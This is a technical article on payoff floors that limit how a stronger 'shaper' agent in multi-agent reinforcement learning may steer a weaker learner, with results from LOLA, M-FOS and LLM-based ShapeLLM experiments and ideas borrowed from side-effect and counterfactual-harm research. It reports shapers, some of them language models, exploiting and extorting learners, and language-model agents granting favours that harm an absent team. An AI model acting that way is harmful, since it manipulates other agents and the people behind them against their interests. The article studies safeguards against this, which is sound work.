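# Payoff Floors for Learners Shaped by a Stronger Agent

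## How a stronger agent can change what a weaker one learns

Opponent shaping is a family of techniques in multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies how several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An ordinary learning agent treats the others as part of that environment and adjusts to what they do. An agent that uses opponent shaping chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what the others learn. Despite the name, the agents need not be rivals, and the influence can leave the others better or worse off.

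A payoff floor limits the stronger agent's influence by requiring that the weaker agent earn at least as much as it would have without that influence. Economists call this condition individual rationality, or a participation constraint, because people who are free to refuse a deal will refuse one that leaves them worse off. An agent that only learns from experience lacks this protection because it has no model of the stronger agent's aims and so no reason to refuse. Whoever builds the stronger agent therefore has to impose the floor.

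### The learner, the shaper and the trial

The usual setting is a repeated game, in which two players play the same small game round after round and can base their moves on earlier rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most studied of these games, each player either cooperates or defects. With one common set of payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, but if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating.

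Researchers group the rounds into episodes. The *learner* keeps one policy (a rule that turns what it has seen into probabilities over its moves) for a whole episode and then updates it. Write $\theta_L$ for the learner's parameters, $\theta_S$ for the other player's, and $V_L(\theta_S, \theta_L)$ for the learner's expected payoff. The simplest kind, a naive learner, takes a step of size $\alpha$ up the gradient of its own payoff:

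$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L + \alpha \nabla_{\theta_L} V_L(\theta_S, \theta_L)$$

This step treats $\theta_S$ as a constant. But the gradient depends on $\theta_S$, so the other player's behaviour helps set the direction the learner moves.

The *shaper* is a player that exploits this dependence. It plans over a *trial*, meaning one full interaction with one learner: $E$ episodes of $T$ rounds, with a learner update after each episode. If $r_S^{e,t}$ is the shaper's payoff in round $t$ of episode $e$, the shaper looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises

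$$U_S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_S^{e,t}\right]$$

A poor early episode is worth accepting if the update that follows makes the learner more profitable later on.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave the first version of the idea, known as LOLA. Their agent does not maximise its payoff against the learner as it stands. It maximises $V_S(\theta_S, \theta_L + \Delta\theta_L)$, its payoff after the learner has taken one more naive step. For a small step this is roughly $V_S + (\Delta\theta_L)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_L}V_S$. Putting in $\Delta\theta_L = \eta\nabla_{\theta_L}V_L$ and differentiating only through the learner's step gives the update

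$$\Delta\theta_S = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_S}V_S + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_L}V_S)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_S}\nabla_{\theta_L}V_L$$

where $\delta$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. The term $\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_S}V_S$ is ordinary learning. The product after it measures how a change in the shaper's behaviour would turn the learner's next step, weighted by how much the shaper stands to gain from that turn. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) generalises this split into a direct term and a shaping term, with LOLA as the case where the thing being steered is the learner's parameters. For the question of a floor, what matters is the place of $V_L$ in the formula. The learner's payoff enters only as a means of predicting its next step. Nothing in the update gives the shaper a reason to make $V_L$ larger.

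Later work pursued the same aim with different methods. LOLA looks only one step ahead, relies on second derivatives that are noisy to estimate, and assumes knowledge of how the other agent learns. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed all three limits with a method called M-FOS. It treats the whole trial as a game in which each move is the choice of a policy for the next episode, and trains the shaper on that game with general-purpose optimisers. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, merged the two networks of M-FOS into one that keeps its memory between episodes, and moved from small payoff tables to gridworlds. In the same year Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, derived an unbiased shaping gradient that doesn't require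 higher derivatives. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained one language model to shape another. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models that, even after their own training has stopped, guide learning opponents towards cooperation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, froze an agent's weights so that it could adapt only within its context, and a second agent still learned to extort it.

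Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tested whether the learner in such experiments is simply responding to a fixed strategy. By the end of their Prisoner's Dilemma runs, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the shaper in only 16.4%. When they replayed the runs with the shaper's final policy in place from the first match, the learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. So the cooperation that the final policy exploited came from how the shaper's behaviour had changed over time, not from that policy itself.

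### One method, five games

The experiment by Garcia Segura and colleagues shows most clearly how shaping can affect a learner, because it applies one method, ShapeLLM, to games with quite different incentives. Both players start as copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open language model, and make each move by generating a single token. Both train with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much one update can change a policy. A trial has 5 episodes of 20 rounds, run in 5 parallel copies. The learner receives a description of the game and the last pair of moves, and updates after every episode. The shaper also receives a running count of all outcomes in the trial, and updates only when the trial ends.

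In the comparison case, two ordinary learners of the same kind train against each other. After training, each pair plays 100 more games. The table gives average payoffs per round over 5 random seeds, or 10 for the unshaped runs of Chicken, Stag Hunt and the modified Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Game | Learner, facing another learner | Learner, facing the shaper | Shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 0.10 | 3.96 |
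| Chicken | 2.00 | 1.01 | 2.98 |
| Matching Pennies | 0.03 | −0.99 | 0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, shaper's payoff modified | 1.00 | 2.86 | 5.88 |

In Chicken, each player either swerves or goes straight. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. If both swerve, each gets 2, and if both go straight, each loses 5. Matching Pennies is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In Stag Hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare, while a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

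The learner loses in three games and gains in two. The shaper's extra information probably doesn't explain the losses. In a control experiment, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two ordinary learners a count of outcomes within the episode. Both players still ended at 1.00 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and payoffs in Matching Pennies stayed near zero. In Chicken, the player with the count came out ahead at first, but the advantage reversed when they changed the other player's starting behaviour. Making the learner warier didn't prevent the losses either. Learners that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time all ended between 0.01 and 0.07 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

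The learner's own payoffs are identical in the games in the top and bottom rows of the table. The researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, which made it the shaper's best possible outcome, and otherwise changed only some training settings. Raising the shaper's payoff increased the learner's from 0.10 to 2.86. No such change was necessary in Stag Hunt, because the shaper's best outcome was already the learner's best.

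Results from earlier methods are just as mixed, and the causes can be more arbitrary. Lu and colleagues scored the Prisoner's Dilemma in years of prison, so mutual cooperation is worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −2. A naive learner got −1.98 against another naive learner and −1.52 against LOLA, so LOLA helped it. Whether M-FOS helped or hurt the learner depended on the optimiser used to train M-FOS. With PPO, the learner got −2.14, which is worse than it did against another naive learner. With a genetic algorithm and the same objective, it got −1.69, which is better.

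Khan and colleagues left the shaper's reward alone and changed the game. In Coin Game, where players collect coloured coins and taking the other player's colour costs that player 2, their shaper left the learner with −3.35 per episode, against 0.26 for a learner paired with its own kind. In a gridworld version of the Prisoner's Dilemma the learner rose from 5.56 to 21.49. (They also warn that an experienced agent can win Coin Game by reaching every coin first, so some of the damage there may come from starving the learner of experience.)

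Any benefit the learner gets from shaping is therefore a by-product. It appears when the shaper's reward, the game and the training procedure happen to favor the learner, so a designer who wants it reliably has to make it an explicit requirement. This doesn't imply that shaping is usually harmful.

### Why a kinder reward is not enough

A shaper can be rewarded for the learner's success as well as its own. The Cooperative AI Foundation's article *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes a version of M-FOS whose reward was the average payoff of all players. This version led every opponent tested to full mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas the self-interested version exploited them. The article concludes that when learning agents face a strong shaper, fair cooperation has to be secured from outside.

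An average still lets one player's gain offset the other's loss. In the Chicken game above, two swerving players earn 2 + 2, and a player who goes straight against a swerver earns 3 + 1. The totals are equal, so a shaper rewarded with the average has no reason to spare the learner the worse outcome. In Matching Pennies every outcome sums to zero, so that shaper's reward is the same whether the learner gets −0.99 or 0. The shaper can also be the one who loses. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered rewarding their shaper with the sum of both payoffs and found that this moves the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the learner defects, which is very good for the learner but leaves the shaper with nothing in the original game.

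A floor rules out one kind of trade and leaves the rest of the shaper's objective as it was. Let $U_L(\pi)$ be the learner's expected total payoff over the trial when the shaper plays $\pi$, and let $U_L^{0}$ be the *baseline*, the learner's expected total without the shaper's influence. The floor is

$$U_L(\pi) \;\geq\; U_L^{0}$$

and the shaper's problem becomes maximising $U_S(\pi)$ over the policies that satisfy it. One way to train under such a condition is to attach a weight to the learner's payoff and raise it for as long as the learner falls short.

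The floor is a modest demand. If it is set at −2, the payoff of mutual defection in the M-FOS version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner's −2.14 violates it. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against an opponent that could see its next policy and compute a near-perfect response. There, M-FOS settled on something close to zero-determinant extortion, a strategy that ties the two payoffs together along a line favouring the extortioner while keeping it in the victim's interest to cooperate. A player who always defects can never do worse than −2, so this kind of extortion cannot push a best-responding victim below the floor. The floor therefore permits it, and ensuring that the gains are shared evenly requires a further condition.

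### Two neighbouring ideas

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. The floor keeps the learner from doing worse than the baseline, so the result is a Pareto improvement if the shaper gains. This happens in Stag Hunt, where both players end with payoffs near 4. No Pareto improvement is possible in a zero-sum game such as Matching Pennies, because any gain for the shaper is an equal loss for the learner. A shaper under an exact floor can therefore do no better than the baseline in that game.

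*Regret* is the standard way to judge a learner, and it is easy to confuse with a shortfall below the floor. It compares what the learner earned with what its best single action would have earned against the moves the other player actually made:

$$R_L = \max_{a}\sum_{t} r_L(a, a_S^{t}) \;-\; \sum_{t} r_L(a_L^{t}, a_S^{t})$$

Here $t$ runs over all rounds played, and $a_L^{t}$ and $a_S^{t}$ are the learner's and shaper's moves in round $t$. A learner is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as play goes on. Swap regret is a stricter measure that compares the learner's payoff with what it would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another.

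Regret compares the learner's payoff with the best it could have earned against the same moves by the shaper. The floor is based on what the learner would have earned without the shaper's influence, when the shaper's moves would usually have been different. In ShapeLLM's game of Chicken, the shaped learner swerves against a shaper that almost always goes straight. Swerving is the right reply, so the learner's regret is close to zero, but its payoff is half the average of an unshaped learner. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always earns exactly one point more than cooperating, so a learner that always cooperates has a regret of 1 per round, whether it earns almost nothing because the shaper exploits it or does well because both cooperate. So neither low nor high regret settles whether the floor holds.

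### What the formula leaves open

The inequality is short because it takes four decisions as already made.

"Without the shaper's influence" could mean that the learner faces another naive learner, as in the ShapeLLM comparison, or a fixed policy, or nobody at all. Khan and colleagues tested the first two cases. In their gridworld Prisoner's Dilemma, learners paired with each other earned 5.56, while a fresh learner facing an agent that had already finished training earned 6.96. A payoff of 6 would therefore be above the floor set by the first case but below the floor set by the second.

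The period over which payoffs are counted matters because shaping often does the learner no harm at first. In the runs by Lee and colleagues, the learner's reward per round halved between the opening rounds and the last ones, so measuring only the early rounds would have shown little harm. The formula above counts the whole trial. The ShapeLLM payoffs cannot establish whether a floor on the learner's total payoff held, because they cover only play after training and leave out what the learner earned or lost during it.

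A floor on the learner's expected payoff must also specify what the expectation averages over, such as the learner's starting policy, chance, or perhaps a population of different learners. In Chicken, the baseline of 2.00 averages equal numbers of runs that ended near 1 and near 3, so half of the unshaped learners did no better than the shaped ones and the other half did far better. The same problem is smaller in Stag Hunt, where nine in ten unshaped runs ended with both players hunting hare for 1 and the tenth reached 4. Shaping raised the average learner's payoff from 1.30 to 3.96, but a floor applied strictly to each run would count that tenth learner as slightly worse off.

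Finally, enforcing the baseline as a payoff floor requires a good estimate of it. This is easy in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, where every unshaped run ended at 1.00. In Chicken, ten runs gave a 95% interval of 2.00 ± 0.58, so a shaped learner earning 1.6 could be well below its true baseline or slightly above it.

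## Choosing what counts as no influence

A payoff floor compares the learner's payoff in actual play with its payoff in a hypothetical trial. The designer has to decide who, if anyone, replaces the shaper in that trial. The designer can choose nobody, an ordinary learner or a fixed strategy, or can leave the opponent unspecified and use the payoff the learner can guarantee against any opponent.

### Four baselines in the same games

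If the learner stays out, its baseline must come from outside the game, because a payoff table has no entry for not playing. The baseline might be 0 for an idle learner and much higher for one with other work. It is clearest when the learner has a task it can do alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies this baseline to software that suggests possible answers to a human expert. The software can cause harm only in cases the expert would have got right unaided, and the designer looks for settings that keep the expected harm below a chosen limit.

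For their comparison, Garcia Segura and colleagues replaced the shaper with an ordinary learner. This is probably the closest to what people mean by "without the shaper", since some agent usually has to fill that role. But ordinary learners often do badly together, which lowers the baseline.

A fixed-strategy baseline keeps the shaper in the game but removes its ability to adjust as the learner learns. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) defines the relevant outcome, in which the shaper picks the fixed strategy that serves it best, given that the learner will find the best reply. A no-regret learner does find one if the shaper never changes its play. The shaper then earns its Stackelberg value, which, according to *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019), is never less than it would get in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The learner,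 however, can earn less than in a Nash equilibrium. Chicken has an equilibrium in which the learner goes straight and earns 3, but the shaper's best commitment is to go straight itself, which leaves the learner with 1.

The last candidate is the learner's security level,

$$\max_{x}\min_{a_S} r_L(x, a_S)$$

where $x$ is a move or a random mix of moves by the learner and $a_S$ is any move by the opponent. It requires nothing but the learner's payoff table.

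The next table gives the payoff floor per round under each baseline in four of the ShapeLLM games, assuming an idle learner earns 0. The ordinary-learner figures are measurements, and the fixed-strategy and security figures follow from the games' payoffs.

| Game | Idle | Ordinary learner in the seat | Shaper's best fixed move or mix | Security level | Shaped learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
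| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 0 | 2.00 | 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 1.30 | 4 | 1 | 3.96 |

The shaped learner falls short of only the ordinary-learner baseline in Chicken, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it meets only the idleness baseline. No single baseline is always the strictest. In Stag Hunt, the shaper's best fixed move is to hunt stag and the learner's best reply is the same, which raises the floor to 4, slightly above the shaped learner's payoff of 3.96.

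The fixed-strategy column assumes that the shaper repeats a move or a random mix. In a repeated game, a fixed strategy can also react to earlier rounds, as tit-for-tat does by copying the other player's last move. A learner's best reply to tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate, which earns it 3. But the shaper can earn more with a harsher rule. As play moves from mutual cooperation (3 each) towards exploitation (4 for the shaper, 0 for the learner), the shaper gains a third of a point for every point the learner loses. A best-responding learner loses at most two points, because it can always get 1 by defecting, so the shaper can earn at most about 3.67 and the learner's baseline stays near 1. ShapeLLM's shaper earned 3.96, above that limit, because its learner was not best-responding.

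The ordinary-learner baseline seems the best default for a floor meant to reflect the payoff the learner would have received without shaping. The security level is easier to compute and harder to dispute, but in Chicken a floor set at that level would allow all the damage that shaping did.

### Lessons from research on side effects

AI safety researchers faced a similar choice when they tried to stop agents from doing needless damage while pursuing a goal. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward, giving $r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$. Here $s'$ is a baseline state of the world, $d$ measures how far the actual state is from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that this literature uses baselines to measure impact, not performance, so its lessons need translating from states into payoffs.

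The simplest baseline is the world as it stood when the agent started. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests this baseline in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi. If the dish reaches the end of the belt, a hungry person eats it, which can't be undone. The agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. When its penalty is measured against the starting state, it takes the dish off the belt. This is called *interference*, meaning that the agent prevents a change it did not cause.

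For a shaper, the starting-state baseline is what the learner earned when the trial began. Suppose a learner earns 2 per round with a familiar strategy. Left alone, it would try another strategy that pays 1 for a few episodes and eventually pays 3. A shaper that must keep every episode at 2 or above has a reason to stop the learner from experimenting. This baseline is also too lenient when a learner starts badly. If the learner begins at 0.5 and would have reached 2 by itself, the shaper can hold it at 0.5 without breaching the floor.

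*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for interference. The test removes the agent's task reward and keeps only the part that discourages side effects. If any policy then scores higher than the default policy, the agent has an incentive to interfere. A floor passes this test if its baseline is the learner's expected payoff under the default policy, because the default policy meets the floor exactly and exceeding it earns no reward. A floor set at the learner's starting payoff fails whenever the default policy would lower the learner's payoff below that level.

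An *inaction baseline* compares the world with how it would have been had the agent done nothing from the start. This avoids interference but introduces another problem, *offsetting*, which the 2018 paper illustrates with a vase that will fall off a conveyor belt and break. The agent earns a reward for lifting the vase off. But the vase is broken in the inaction world, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward. Similarly, a shaper that earned a bonus for getting a learner to hunt stag, but was penalized for any distance from the unshaped outcome, would collect the bonus and then lead the learner back to hunting hare.

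The penalty's shape matters here as much as its baseline. Krakovna and colleagues write a family of measures as

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t)-V_x(s_t)\big)$$

where each $x$ is a source of value, $V_x$ is the value of a state by that standard, and $w_x$ is a weight. With $f(z)=|z|$ the agent pays for gains as well as losses. With $f(z)=\max(z,0)$ it pays only for losses. A payoff floor resembles the one-sided version, with the learner's payoff as the only source of value. A shaper therefore has no duty to undo a benefit, although the floor doesn't forbid it to do so.

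Some offsetting is desirable. The 2020 paper gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, distinguish effects that are only a means to the task from those that are its goal. The agent should close the door because opening it was only a means to the shopping, whereas an intact vase on the sushi-style belt was the goal. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that undoing an old change can harm people who have since made decisions based on it. Learners are particularly exposed to this harm, because a shaper that has taught a learner to cooperate can go back to defecting at once, and the learner then earns 0 instead of 1 until it has relearned its old policy.

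A *stepwise inaction baseline* eliminates offsetting by comparing the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is then penalized only once for each change. But earlier damage becomes part of the baseline. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the next baseline already includes the vase breaking. In Chicken, suppose a learner that would have ended up going straight for a payoff of 3 has instead learned to swerve. If the designer recomputes the baseline from the learner's present policy, with an opponent that goes straight, the baseline for the next episode is 1. The shaper can then keep the learner's payoff at 1 indefinitely with no recorded shortfall.

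The standard repair is to simulate the future from both states and penalize the agent for delayed effects in advance. In the 2018 experiments, this modified baseline avoided both interference and offsetting. But in the door example, the agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door later, so it has no reason to close it. Likewise, a shaper penalized once for making a learner too trusting would have no reason to teach it to retaliate afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the default policy from the beginning of the episode, which for a shaper is the start of the trial, before its first move.

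A designer still has to specify what the default policy does, and doing nothing is often not an option. ShapeLLM's matrix games require a move every round; a player that produces an illegal token incurs a penalty, and the round is left out of both players' histories. Inaction can also be dangerous, as it would be for an agent driving on a highway. Lindner and colleagues give this example and argue that a baseline should represent safe behaviour. The 2020 paper instead defines the default as what would happen anyway, good or bad. This second definition suits a floor better, but it allows a low baseline wherever the unshaped outcome is poor. Another option is to delegate decisions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a proposal by Kosoy that uses the expected performance of an agent that always hands its decisions to a human as the reference. A shaper's equivalent would be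 to let a specified ordinary player choose all its moves.

### Rewarding an agent for others' prospects

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, took a more direct route and put other agents' expected future returns into the acting agent's reward. In their basic setting the agent finishes its task first and the others act afterwards. It doesn't know exactly who they are or what they want, so it works with a probability distribution $P(V)$ over possible value functions, each giving the future return from a state. When the agent finishes in state $s'$, its reward is

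$$\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

where $r_1$ is its ordinary reward and $\gamma$ discounts the future. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much weight it gives to itself and to others. Before finishing, it receives only $\alpha_1 r_1$. This can tempt an agent to put off finishing if others' prospects are bad. They prove that the temptation disappears if there is no discounting, every step costs the agent something, and it has a policy that always finishes.

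This reward encourages help as well as discouraging harm. To discourage harm alone, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replace $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'),V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The agent then loses reward for making others worse off than they were at the start, but gets no extra reward for making them better off. The cap applies to each value function separately, so an unusually large gain under one cannot make up for a loss under another. But they warn that within a single value function the agent may still cause harm and do just enough good to cancel it.

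A floor on a trial's total payoff has the same gap. Over 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an ordinary-learner baseline sets the floor at 100. The shaper can meet it by cooperating for 34 rounds, which gives the learner 102, and then exploiting the learner for the remaining 66, which gives it nothing. If the learner keeps cooperating throughout, the shaper earns 366, or 3.66 per round, almost the 3.67 that the best fixed extortion would bring. Applying the floor to each episode separately would prevent this particular trade.

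*Be Considerate* also differs importantly from shaping because the other agents in its model follow fixed policies and don't learn. Its capped version uses the starting-state baseline too, so it has the same interference problem. Any finite weight on others' losses can also leave some losses worth causing. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents asked one another for favours, some of which would harm an absent team. Penalising harmful favours cut the harm rate on them from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of all favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of those asking for help fell by the same amount.

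### Harm relative to a default

Defining harm also requires specifying what would otherwise have happened. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes two families of definitions. Under counterfactual definitions, a decision harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Under causal definitions, the decision has to be a cause of harm.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, developed the first account into a measure that takes a default action $\bar a$ as an explicit input. If the agent took action $a$ and the outcome was $y$, the harm is

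$$h(a,y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,Y_{\bar a})-U(a,y)\}\;\big|\;a,y\big]$$

where $U$ is the affected person's utility and $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the same person would have had under the default. Benefit $b$ is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. Averaged over outcomes, they satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \bar a]=\mathbb{E}[b]-\mathbb{E}[h]$$

A floor on the learner's expected payoff requires only that expected benefit at least equal expected harm. Their medical example shows that two treatments can have the same recovery rate but differ in the harm they do. Half of all untreated patients recover. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both lead to 80% recovery, but the first kills no one, whereas half of those killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered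 untreated.

The same thing can happen in Chicken. If unshaped learners earn 1 or 3 with equal probability, a shaper that gives every learner 2 meets the average baseline but leaves the half who would have earned 3 one point worse off. Avoiding this kind of harm can require giving up little benefit. In a dose-response model for the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a slightly lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%.

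One argument for staying with expected payoffs is that comparing options by harm can produce a cycle. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) constructed an example with three tuberculosis treatments in which B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. Expected utility cannot produce such a cycle. Keeping one default fixed for every comparison would also avoid it, but the example is still a good reason not to let the default change with the pair of shapers being compared.

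*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility $d$ in place of a default action. An action harms someone if their utility ends below $d$ and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter where tips are customary but not where they aren't, because $d$ differs even though the causal facts are the same. Richens and colleagues make the same point with golf clubs. Someone who decides not to give a friend a set of clubs does no harm, but a shop clerk who withholds clubs that the customer has already paid for does.

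For a payoff floor, choosing what counts as no influence means specifying either a policy for the shaper's role or a number. The two groups disagree about which works better. Beckers and colleagues object to using a default action because that action can then never count as harmful. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them does no harm even when the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and doesn't imply moral approval, and that the treatment does count as harmful if the default is "no treatment".

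They in turn object to using a fixed number for $d$. Suppose Bob has one dollar, Alice steals some amount from him, and Eve then gives him the same amount. If $d$ is one dollar, Alice counts as having done no harm, because Bob ends with what he had. $d$ would have to rise with the amount stolen for the theft to count as harm. A shaper could benefit from the same loophole if a third party topped up the learner's earnings.

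The causal condition is attractive because it would excuse a shaper when bad luck alone takes the learner below $d$, but it also produces disputed verdicts. When Beckers and colleagues test whether an action caused an outcome, they allow some facts to be held as they actually were while the action changes. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, whom a sniper then shoots. Had the officer tried, a different sniper would have shot the soldier. Holding fixed the fact that the second sniper didn't shoot makes the officer a cause of the death, even though no rescue could have succeeded. Richens and colleagues would instead restrict the comparison to chosen causal paths when a case calls for it, but Beckers and colleagues object that this gives whoever builds the model too much freedom.

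### How either side can corrupt the baseline

If the baseline depends on the shaper's policy $\pi$, the floor becomes $U_L(\pi)\geq U_L^0(\pi)$, and the shaper can satisfy it by lowering the baseline. For example, suppose a learner could leave and get 2 per round with other partners. If the shaper first trains those partners to exploit newcomers, so that leaving is worth only 0.5, it can then satisfy the floor by giving the learner 0.6.

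The closest case in the literature on harm is pre-emption. Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs moments before Eve would have done so. Bob would have lost them anyway, so a plain comparison shows no harm. Richens and colleagues reach the intuitive verdict that Alice harmed Bob by ignoring the effect of her action on Eve. In their comparison, Alice doesn't rob Bob and Eve still holds back, as she actually did. A designer can protect the floor in a similar way by holding the learner's other partners as they were before the shaper affected them. More generally, $U_L^0$ should be independent of $\pi$, which means fixing the default player, the learner's starting policy and its outside opportunities before the shaper acts. An ordinary-learner baseline is no longer independent of $\pi$ if the "ordinary" partners have trained against the shaper.

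The learner's side can overstate the baseline. A naive learner has no motive to exaggerate, but its owner may, and an honest owner may be wrong. Beckers and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that hits a safety fence to avoid a worse crash, injuring its driver, Bob. Bob says he would have escaped unhurt if the car had alerted him. Under their definition, the disagreement is about whether an alert belongs among the alternatives, and Bob's case then depends on a claim about his own driving.

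In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner's owner could gain by exaggerating the baseline. With a true baseline of 1, the shaper can earn at most 3.67 per round. If the owner claims 2, the learner's guaranteed payoff rises by one point, while the shaper's limit falls by only a third of a point, to 3.33. A claim of 3 still leaves the shaper with 3. Beyond that, the shaper's limit falls steeply, and with a claim above 3.67 it would earn less than the 1 it could get as an ordinary learner. The owner can therefore overstate the baseline by a wide margin before the shaper has reason to withdraw. Using a security level as the baseline removes the need to ask about the learner's likely performance, though the owner could still misstate the payoffs. Another remedy is to measure the baseline in separate unshaped runs.

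### When the floor leaves nothing to gain

In a zero-sum game such as Matching Pennies, an ordinary-learner floor prevents the shaper from earning more than an ordinary player would in its place. With a tolerance of 0.05 per round, the shaper could gain at most 0.05 per round, all of it from the learner.

Other baselines change this limit without creating any shared gain. Suppose a weak learner loses 0.3 per round to an ordinary opponent in a game with a security level of 0. An ordinary-learner floor lets the shaper win the same 0.3 per round. A floor at the security level or at an idle baseline of 0 would forbid even that.

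A game that is not zero-sum also leaves the shaper no room to gain if the baseline outcome already gives the players the largest total available. Two ordinary learners in Chicken already share the maximum of 4, so with the learner's floor at 2, the shaper can earn no more than 2. The shaper could earn more only if the designer accepted a lower baseline for the learner, and every extra point would come out of the learner's average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection produces a total of 2 where cooperation would produce 6, so the shaper could rise from 1 to as much as 3.67 while the learner kept its 1. In Stag Hunt, both could rise to 4.

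## Choosing when the floor must hold, with a worked contract

To set the floor, the designer has to choose a baseline and decide over which rounds the learner's gains may offset its losses. The second choice matters because a learner can lose in most rounds of a trial and still finish ahead of its baseline.

Let $N$ be the number of rounds in the trial, $g_t$ the learner's payoff in round $t$ minus its baseline for that round, and $h_n$ the history of play before round $n$. The floor can take four forms.

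- The *whole-trial floor* looks only at the total: $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=1}^{N} g_t\big]\ge 0$.
- The *to-date floor* applies to the running total at every moment: $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} g_t\big]\ge 0$ for every $n$.
- The *onward floor* applies at every moment to what is still to come: $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=n}^{N} g_t \,\big|\, h_n\big]\ge 0$ for every $n$ and every history $h_n$.
- The *every-round floor* allows no offsetting at all: $\mathbb{E}[g_n \mid h_n]\ge 0$ for every $n$ and every $h_n$.

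The every-round floor implies the other three. Setting $n=N$ in the to-date floor, or $n=1$ in the onward floor, gives the whole-trial floor. But a trial can satisfy the to-date floor and violate the onward floor, or the reverse.

The earlier Prisoner's Dilemma shaper, which cooperates for 34 rounds and then exploits the learner for 66, meets the to-date floor because the learner's 102 points keep it ahead of a baseline that reaches only 100 by the end. It fails the onward floor because from round 35 the learner can expect no more points, while the baseline offers 66. If the shaper exploited the learner first, the to-date floor would fail in the first round, but the onward floor would hold throughout because the learner's remaining payoff, 102 points at the start, would always exceed the baseline's.

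The right form of floor depends largely on who can end the trial. If the trial's length is certain and nobody can leave, a floor on the total may be enough. If the shaper's operator might stop early, the learner needs the to-date floor, because promised gains may never arrive. If the learner's owner can withdraw it, the onward floor is what makes staying worthwhile at every point. The every-round floor suits a learner that cannot carry a loss from one round to the next, such as a trader with no reserves.

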